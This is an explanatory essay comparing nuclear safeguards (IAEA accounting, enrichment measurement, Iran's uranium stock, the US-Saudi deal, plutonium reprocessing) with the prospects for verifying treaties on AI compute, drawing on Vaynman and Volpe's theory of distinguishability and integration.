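# Telling weapons use from civilian use in nuclear materials and in AI compute

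## What inspectors check and why telling uses apart matters

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear technology is the standard example. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive core of a bomb, so a country with a working nuclear industry has already done much of the work of a weapons programme. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the great majority of countries have renounced nuclear weapons and opened their civilian programmes to outside checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out these checks, called safeguards, through inspection and accounting.

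Governments and researchers have begun to ask whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence. Inspectors would look at compute, meaning the chips that run AI systems or the amount of calculation done on them. A treaty might limit the largest AI projects or forbid particular military uses, and inspectors would then have to judge whether a data centre complied. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes rely on a marker, a measurable property that separates permitted from prohibited activity. It is much less clear that a data centre has one.

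### One material, two uses

The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the making of weapons material. Peaceful technology can lead to weapons material by two routes.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. A uranium bomb needs the rarer isotope, and most modern power reactors need a higher share of it than natural uranium contains. Enrichment plants raise that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that the same plant can make both reactor fuel and weapons material, because its operators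 can keep enriching the uranium until it is usable in a weapon.

Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which fissions readily. Nobody can build a bomb with this plutonium while it stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing removes that obstacle by chemically separating the plutonium and uranium from the used fuel. Countries also reprocess for civilian reasons, to manage waste or to make new fuel, so inspectors cannot tell from a large stock of separated plutonium alone whether its owner means to burn it in reactors or to build weapons.

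### What the standard agreement requires

Each country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a safeguards agreement based on a common template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards do not cover mines and ore mills, and the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

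Inspectors start from the state's own declarations of what it holds. The state sends an initial report of all its nuclear material, and for every facility it describes the location, purpose, capacity, layout, and path that material takes through the building. It must send this design information for a new facility before any nuclear material arrives there. After the initial report, the state reports each change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened.

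The IAEA then audits the books. The state divides its facilities into material balance areas, zones small enough for operators to measure what enters and leaves, and for each zone the IAEA works out a sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, takes in 300 and ships out 280. Its records should show 520, so if a physical count finds 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure. The missing kilogram is probably measurement error if the uncertainty is two kilograms, but it needs explaining if the uncertainty is fifty grams. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

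Inspectors cannot recount all the material every week, so they rely on seals and cameras between counts. If a tamper-indicating seal on a container is intact, the last measurement of its contents still holds. The IAEA has also long used movement, radiation and power monitors. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first task on returning to Iran after the attacks on its nuclear sites would be to check whether the old seals had held and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

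Inspectors compare reports with records, make their own measurements and take samples. On routine visits they can go only to strategic points fixed in advance. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent and a week for most others, but can make some visits unannounced. If the state's information is not enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection with wider access, after consulting the state. The agency must protect commercial secrets and ask for no more information than it needs.

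Safeguards rules allow more inspection where the material is more dangerous. INFCIRC/153 measures material in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the plain weight, and for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 4 percent is therefore 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne at 90 percent is 810. For sites above five effective kilograms, the ceiling on routine inspection is based on an allowance of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor and at least 450 for each other plant, except sealed stores, that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent.

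### Diversion "for purposes unknown"

Paragraph 28 gives the aim of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Timely can mean within one month. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that this is its detection goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (IAEA, 2025).

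The words "purposes unknown" mean that inspectors need not prove a weapons purpose. They only need to find that material has left its declared use and that the state cannot account for it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a study of the agreement's key terms, calls the phrase essential because the standard of proof would be unrealistic without it. Inspectors are unlikely ever to come across a finished weapon, and are more likely to find signs of work that might be related to one.

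Carlson is equally firm that the IAEA's Board of Governors, the committee of member states that rules on such cases, cannot infer diversion merely from not knowing the purpose. It needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, and it must seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers. Paragraph 19 sets a lower bar for reporting a state to the UN Security Council. The Board may do so if it concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that all the material has stayed out of weapons, once the state has had every reasonable chance to provide reassurance. The negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding. Blocking inspectors therefore helps a state less than it might hope, because the resulting uncertainty can itself become grounds for a report. By Carlson's count, the agency has reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North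 Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

Bookkeeping misses material that nobody declared. Iraq's hidden weapons programme, exposed in the early 1990s, led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew conclusions for 175 of them. For 75, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 with the protocol in force, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material, according to the agency statement in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). All of these checks depend on access. In November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into an enrichment plant that it had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly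 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training changes the weights. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process many times. Inference is running the model to produce output without changing the weights, as when a chatbot answers a customer.

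Training AI models and running them for customers both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units, the chips that fill most AI data centres, do thousands of these multiplications at once. Their makers first designed them to draw images for video games. Scientists then adopted them to simulate weather, molecules and flowing air, which takes much the same arithmetic, though often with more digits of precision. An operator can switch a chip from one job to another by loading a different program, without changing the hardware. Some companies train on a cluster by night and serve customers from it by day.

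The usual unit for an amount of AI calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. During inference a typical language model needs about two FLOP per weight for every word fragment it processes. Training also has to work out the adjustments, which brings the figure to about six. Take a model with 100 billion weights and train it on 10 trillion word fragments:

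*6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

A 500-token answer from the finished model takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. Sixty billion such answers take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as training the model did, and a service with a billion users reaches that total after sixty answers per user. An inspector who could see only the total could not tell whether the chips had trained a model or answered users. Workloads also leave traces in power draw and in traffic between chips, and researchers have tested how well those traces identify a workload.

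### Kind, amount and purpose

An inspector may want to know what kind of work is going on, how much of it there is, and what it is for. Evidence can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

| | Nuclear example | Computing example |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind** | Does this plant reprocess used fuel or only store it? | Is this cluster training a model or running a finished one? |
| **Amount** | How many kilograms of uranium are here, and at what enrichment level? | How many FLOP went into this training run? |
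| **Purpose** | Is this plutonium for reactor fuel or for bombs? | Will this image-reading model count crops or pick targets? |

Safeguards mainly check the kind and amount of nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 turns the question of purpose, as far as possible, into one of amount, namely whether all the material is still where the state said it would be. This works because uranium and plutonium are physical, so a kilogram missing from one store must be somewhere else, and there are few innocent places it could be. Computation leaves no residue to weigh, and an engineer can copy a finished model to another building without removing it from the original disk. A computing treaty could borrow the rule about unknown purposes and treat undeclared work as a breach whatever it was for, but it would first need a way to account for work that leaves so little evidence.

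### A theory of inspectable technology

States negotiating over weapons want enough information to catch cheating while revealing as little as possible about everything else. Vaynman and Volpe build their theory on this tension. They argue that almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label "dual use" explains little. In their theory, the important differences between technologies lie on two separate scales.

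Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look physically different, follow different development paths and are deployed in different patterns, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a freighter by its heavy guns and armour. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring, because outsiders can see a violation without recognising it. The concept began in nuclear studies with Volpe's 2019 article on 3D printing in nuclear programmes.

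Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and military organisations. Two indicators of it are the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies spread. High integration makes inspections riskier for the country being inspected. An inspector who enters a drone factory to check for armed models may also learn how the unarmed military ones work, how many the country could build in a war, and how a commercial firm makes its batteries. According to the theory, inspectors must see more of a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but how much damage this does depends on integration.

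| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Low | Low | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Agreement possible with restricted inspection, or none | Warships |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" where agreement fails | Cyber weapons |

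In the dead zone, states need close inspection to detect cheating, but such inspection is too risky for them to allow.

Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology a low score for distinguishability on all four attributes: civilian and weapons programmes use the same plants, they share a development path until the last stage, a weapons programme can pass for an energy programme, and conversion is fast once the material exists. They quote a US official who argued in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". In their account, low integration rescued the NPT. Nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a foreigner who walks through one learns little beyond nuclear matters. West German officials worried in 1967 about Soviet industrial espionage through the IAEA, but only about nuclear secrets. Enrichment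 level is still a useful marker because inspectors can measure it once inside, and states let them in because the visits revealed little else.

### How well the evidence supports it

No accepted list of military technologies existed, so Vaynman and Volpe made one. They included every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They excluded components, support equipment and means of production, which left 24 technologies. They used a written codebook to score each technology high or low on each scale, with separate integration scores for the military and civilian sides. They counted five technologies twice because their character changed over time, which made 29 episodes. For each episode, they looked at whether states had reached an agreement,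 how those states verified it, and what the negotiators said about detection and secrecy.

They rate 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. None counts against it. The moderate case is biotechnology since 1953, which falls in the dead zone but is still covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though that treaty has no verification protocol.

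The tally is less persuasive than the histories of single technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found that Soviet space launches and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington demanded inspections of both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits in the SALT treaties. Other scholars attribute this to reconnaissance satellites, which had also improved in those years. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that pointed to the physical differences between the rockets.

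Military and civilian uses of spacecraft became harder to tell apart during the 1970s. Early satellites were few, specialised and easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspection clause. Once spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, a craft designed to approach and repair a satellite could also be used to destroy one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could find no way to prove that it was harmless. A 1984 Reagan administration report described two obstacles to verification. Anti-satellite capability was inherent in systems built for other missions, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance", and inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems. Yet the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979,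 during the first round of talks, which makes it unlikely that bad relations alone explain the failures. The comparison cannot show whether the difficulty of telling satellites apart mattered more than their wider use, because both increased in the same decade.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge several limits. They isolate the effect of technology by holding politics, power and enforcement equal, though these are never equal in real cases. Their outcomes mix bargains between equals with export-control clubs and with terms that victors imposed on a defeated country, where technology may have mattered little. After the First World War, for instance, Allied inspectors had to sort military from civilian machine tools across about 7,000 German factories. They often could not tell them apart, so they made repeated surprise visits, which Germany could not refuse. Because the terms were imposed, Vaynman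 and Volpe score three such episodes as neutral.

The paper's method of counting failures has a further weakness. It counts motor vehicles, which sit in the dead zone, as strong support, although its summary of outcomes lists no agreement and no serious attempt at one. If nobody sought a treaty, its absence is weak evidence of an obstacle. The paper leaves semiconductors and high-performance computers out of its dataset for this same reason. In a quick exercise outside the dataset, it rates both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but adds that states have had little reason to limit them.

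Vaynman and Volpe are extrapolating when they forecast that arms control over AI will fail. They expect that inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, because only the software will reveal a military purpose, and that states will refuse because AI will be integrated into so much else that they own. But the forecast treats AI as a single technology, and in the nuclear case states reached agreement by singling out a narrow part of a technology that they could not police as a whole. A handful of very large training sites might be less integrated than AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with AI systems rather than whether they possess them. Other states could then watch for the effects of these systems without inspecting them, but could respond only after the damage was done.

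## Iran's uranium: enrichment level as a sign of weapons use

Enrichment level comes closer to being a marker of weapons use than anything else nuclear inspectors measure, because civilian industry has little use for uranium enriched to very high levels. Iran is the hardest test of this marker so far. Between 2019 and 2025, the country went from making reactor-grade uranium to holding several hundred kilograms enriched to 60 percent. IAEA inspectors measured nearly all of it, but governments still disagreed about what it was for. Inspectors have been unable to measure the stockpile since June 2025.

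### How inspectors measure enrichment

The gas in enrichment centrifuges is uranium hexafluoride. To measure its enrichment most accurately, inspectors take a few grams from a storage cylinder, seal the sample and send it to a laboratory, often the agency's own at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. There, a mass spectrometer gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 therefore reach different detectors, and technicians compare the counts. The error is usually well under 1 percent of the measured value, but shipping and analysis can take weeks.

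Inspectors can make a rougher measurement of enrichment on the spot with portable radiation instruments. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 kiloelectronvolts, and uranium-238 does not. Uranium absorbs these rays, so only those from a shallow surface layer of a thick piece reach the detector. The count is therefore proportional to the enrichment and does not depend on the size of the piece. Inspectors calibrate the instrument on uranium of known enrichment and correct for the container wall.

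Gas in a pipe is too thin for that method. A monitor fixed to the pipe combines the gamma count, which depends on the amount of uranium-235, with the pressure and temperature, which give the total amount of gas. The IAEA ran such monitors in Iran until June 2022.

These instruments all measure uranium that inspectors have already located, but swipe samples can also reveal undeclared uranium. Enrichment plants leak traces of gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across. An inspector wipes floors, pipes or equipment with a cotton cloth. Laboratory staff then find the uranium particles on the cloth and measure them one at a time, because an average over the whole cloth would hide a few highly enriched grains among thousands of ordinary ones.

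Inspectors can tell from a uranium particle how enriched the material was, but not how much of it there was or, usually, when it was enriched. The particle may also have come from somewhere else. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iranian officials said they came from second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported this explanation for most of the particles.

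### What the levels mean

| Enrichment level | Typical use | Uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the separation work needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | About 140 | None |
| 5 percent | Power reactors (usually 3 to 5 percent) | 19 | About two-thirds |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors | 4 | About nine-tenths |
| 60 percent | Very few civilian uses | 0.7 | More than 97 percent |
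| 90 percent | Nuclear weapons | 0.1 | All |

The last column is calculated with the standard formula for separation work, for a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Assuming a different percentage in the waste changes the figures by a few points. The Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives no figures but also describes enrichment to 20 percent as the "significant majority" of the work.

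Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238, and so much of the effort comes early because most of those atoms are removed early. A plant has to remove about 120 of every 140 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5 percent, another 15 to reach 20 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent. A country with a stock at 60 percent has almost finished enriching, although it would still have to build the weapon.

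Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is by convention called highly enriched. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium a bomb needs, and somewhere below 20 percent the amount becomes impractical. The physics doesn't change abruptly at 20 percent, and a bomb can work with uranium enriched well below 90 percent. But the IAEA's safeguards rules do change abruptly there. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as one significant quantity if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kilograms if it is below. One significant quantity is therefore 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, but about 377 kilograms at 19.9 percent. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for uranium at 20 percent or more, and within one year for uranium below that.

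Civilian demand can also change. Several new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, so uranium at 15 percent is a weaker sign of weapons work than it was when hardly any power company wanted it.

Inspectors can learn little about a plant from the enrichment level of its uranium, because operators can feed enriched gas through the same centrifuges again. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Fordow, an Iranian plant inside a mountain, was producing uranium enriched up to 5, 20 and 60 percent when inspectors last visited on 10 June 2025. Two days later Iran told the agency that it meant to switch one unit from making 5 percent uranium to making 20 percent, a change that counting centrifuges would not reveal. The agency asked for details so that it could adapt its checks before the switch.

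### The 2015 limits and the move to 60 percent

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level (about 203 kilograms of uranium). In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

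The negotiators set both limits far below anything usable in a bomb, so that inspectors would see a breach early and would not have to work out what Iran intended. Uranium at 3.67 percent is ordinary power-reactor fuel, and a country could hold several tonnes of it for commercial reasons. Any uranium at 5 percent would break the deal, whatever it was for.

The IAEA checked these commitments from January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps. It exceeded both the stock limit and the enrichment limit in July 2019, began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021, and stopped carrying out the deal entirely that February. In April 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent.

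Iranian officials said the 60 percent uranium was for making medical isotopes. They also presented it as an answer to an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant days earlier, which they blamed on Israel. They described Iran's wider retreat from the deal as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a declared stock at 60 percent does not in itself break the treaty. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium at that level.

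The amount of highly enriched uranium Iran accumulated makes the medical explanation hard to believe, although isotope producers elsewhere have long irradiated such uranium in reactors. Producers worldwide together used roughly 40 to 50 kilograms a year before most of them moved to lower enrichment, and Iran accumulated about ten times that annual amount. Iran's own facilities did not need the material either. The Tehran Research Reactor runs on 20 percent fuel, and the plant next to it that separates medical isotopes was not processing any uranium targets, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency also notes that no other state without nuclear weapons under the NPT has produced such uranium.

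Although the civilian explanation for the 60 percent stock is weak, Iran may have built it up without having decided to build a bomb. It could have wanted a bargaining chip, or the ability to build a bomb quickly if it later chose to. In March 2025, while the stock was still growing, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Inspectors could measure how much more enrichment the uranium would need for a weapon, but that measurement was consistent with all of these intentions.

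### Traces of 84 percent

In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. They took swipe samples the next day, and a laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade and far above the declared 60 percent.

One explanation was that Iran had secretly tried enriching uranium to near-weapons levels. The undeclared change in the plant fitted this explanation. Iran said the level had fluctuated by accident, either when the plant began making 60 percent uranium in late 2022 or when staff replaced a cylinder of feed gas. Centrifuge plants do take time to settle after a change, and a brief overshoot would leave particles behind.

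Inspectors could not distinguish between the two explanations from the particles alone, so they looked for a quantity of uranium enriched above 60 percent, which sustained production would have left in the cylinders and the accounts. They found none. In May 2023 the IAEA reported that Iran's information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation, which fell short of confirming it, and that the agency had no further questions for the time being. A short deliberate trial could have left much the same traces as an accident, so the evidence counted against steady production at 84 percent but did not show whether the episode was deliberate.

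### The stock in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that on the first day of the attacks Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in all forms, nearly 49 times the 2015 limit. About 9,040 kilograms of this was in the form of hexafluoride. The table divides the hexafluoride by enrichment level and converts each batch to effective kilograms, the unit the agency uses to plan its inspections. The conversion assumes that each batch is enriched to the top of its range.

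| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 at most (kg) | Effective kilograms at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2,391.1 | 48 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 301 | 15 |
| 20 percent | 184.1 | 37 | 7 |
| 60 percent | 440.9 | 265 | 159 |

The 60 percent uranium made up about a twentieth of the hexafluoride by weight and close to nine-tenths of it in effective kilograms. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the past operation of the plants. The stock came to ten and a half significant quantities, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, an Associated Press story, reports that Grossi warned Iran could build as many as ten bombs from the stock if it chose to, but cautioned that this does not mean Iran has one.

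On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Some of the unanswered questions about these concerned weapons research that Iran had carried out years before. The finding was not based on Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium, which Iran had declared and inspectors could locate. Grossi told the Board that week that both the growing stock and the unanswered questions were serious concerns, and that the agency could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve those questions, according to UN News (2025).

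### Inspectors lose access

The IAEA had been losing information for years before the bombing. When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made while production was unmonitored. It could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but it could no longer be confident that Iran had no spare centrifuges for an undeclared plant.

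After the attacks began, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution calling for information about the stock. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board the same day that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the situation (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". New American and Israeli attacks followed on 28 February.

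Iran has a case for keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites. Bombed tunnels are dangerous, a new survey of them could help an enemy choose targets, and Grossi himself has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The agency replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Facts in its June 2026 report also weaken Iran's argument. Thirteen of the 22 declared facilities had escaped the 2025 attacks, yet in the period the report covers inspectors reached only the power station at Bushehr. Iran had not sent the required written account of the uranium at the damaged sites. It had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency offered to begin by examining the plant's design information in an office in Tehran, but Iran did not take up the offer.

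Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 percent uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. Satellites cannot measure enrichment either, because the gamma rays from uranium-235 do not get through rock or reach a satellite, and a cylinder of uranium at 60 percent looks the same from outside as one at 5 percent.

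In a September 2026 statement published by the UK government (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. According to the agency's confidential report of 13 November, which Reuters saw, inspectors did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. They had planned to visit it seventeen months earlier, on the day the bombing began. Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnel complex, where Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably located.

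Inspectors therefore cannot use enrichment level, the best marker in nuclear safeguards, on the stock that matters most. If they returned, they could weigh the cylinders, sample the gas and compare the result with the 440.9 kilograms in their records. Until then, the agency cannot say whether Iran has moved the uranium, enriched it further or left it under the rubble. It told Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place.

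### The planned US-Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and nobody has shown that it has broken its NPT obligations. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that could lead to an enrichment plant. The Altoona Mirror (2026) noted that the announcement came during a war that the United States and Israel had launched partly to destroy Iran's ability to make a bomb.

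Under the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement, the two governments must complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing before enrichment can begin. Enrichment would initially be capped at 5 percent, and the governments could raise the cap to 20 percent after a further study. One option under discussion is a plant that Americans would build and run, without Saudi access to the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under an agreement of this kind, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

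Non-proliferation experts have criticised the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal for not barring Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Saudi officials say they want to make reactor fuel for domestic use and export. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association says a plant licensed to enrich uranium to 20 percent would do all but a small part of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

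Supporters answer that the checks are adequate and that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy the technology from China. The Saudis would not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, but a separate safeguards agreement would let IAEA inspectors visit sites of US-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples there. Grossi has called these terms "very satisfactory". The Arms Control Association objects that they cover only those sites and apparently give the agency no right to visit undeclared sites. Both judgements can be right, because inspectors at the joint plant would quickly notice uranium above the permitted level, but the agreement would help them much less to find a second plant elsewhere.

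Congress has not stopped the deal. The Senate rejected an attempt to block it, 50 votes to 49, on 8 December 2026 (Zengerle, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Days before the vote, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, had expected the deal to come into force that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

Washington has pressed Iran to give up enrichment altogether but is prepared to help Saudi Arabia start. The centrifuges and the 5 percent uranium would be much the same in both countries. The governments differ in their records and in how far Washington trusts them, neither of which inspectors can measure at the plant. The United Arab Emirates accepted a stricter arrangement in 2009, promising the United States that it would neither enrich nor reprocess. Any enrichment plant there would be a breach, whatever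 its purpose. In Saudi Arabia, inspectors would have to measure the uranium inside the plant repeatedly.

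## Plutonium in North Korea and Japan: reprocessing as a sign of weapons use

Plutonium has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level to help tell weapons use from civilian use. Power stations and weapons programmes both produce it in reactors, and inspectors treat nearly all of it as usable in a bomb once a plant has separated it from used fuel. The closest thing to a sign of weapons use is this separation, called reprocessing, but both North Korea and Japan have done it. Suspicions about a few kilograms in North Korea led to an international crisis in 1993. Japan has 9.9 tonnes in the country, and the IAEA reports no sign that any of it has been diverted from peaceful use.

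### The hope of denaturing

In 1946 a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advised Dean Acheson's US government committee on international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sorted nuclear activities into "safe" and "dangerous". An activity was safe if, with little supervision, it could not help to make a bomb, whatever its operators intended. The report classed medical tracers and small research reactors as safe, and uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and plants that separate plutonium as dangerous.

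*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency run every activity it classed as dangerous. It argued that inspection alone would be unworkable while rival nations competed in that work.

Power reactors were a marginal case, and the consultants counted some of them as safe because they assumed operators could "denature" the fuel. Operators would mix the plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope of the same element, making it unusable in bombs but still useful in a reactor. Isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions, so a government could not separate them by ordinary chemistry and would need a plant similar to an enrichment plant. The consultants thought a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

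Twelve days after the report came out, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified this hope in a statement issued by the Department of State (1946). They said that denaturing affected each material differently and in some cases would only make a bomb less effective. They added that nobody should count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that the country had no hidden plant for reversing the denaturing.

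Denaturing largely worked for uranium. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238, which is why inspectors can learn so much from the enrichment level. The natural candidate for denaturing plutonium was plutonium-240, which builds up in fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time. But plutonium-240 does not spoil plutonium for weapons as thoroughly as uranium-238 spoils uranium, so power stations do not denature the plutonium they produce.

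### The 1962 test and the dispute over grade

American officials call plutonium weapons-grade if it contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240. Plutonium from an ordinary power station is roughly a quarter plutonium-240, because power companies leave fuel in the reactor for years to get the most electricity out of it. The isotope mix is therefore evidence of how operators ran the reactor, but only weak evidence of their purpose, since they also remove fuel early when it is damaged.

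In a 1962 underground test in Nevada, the United States exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium. It yielded less than 20 kilotons and confirmed that such plutonium could be used to make a nuclear explosive, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The government declassified these facts in July 1977, three months after President Carter halted plans for commercial reprocessing in the United States. In 1974, India had tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

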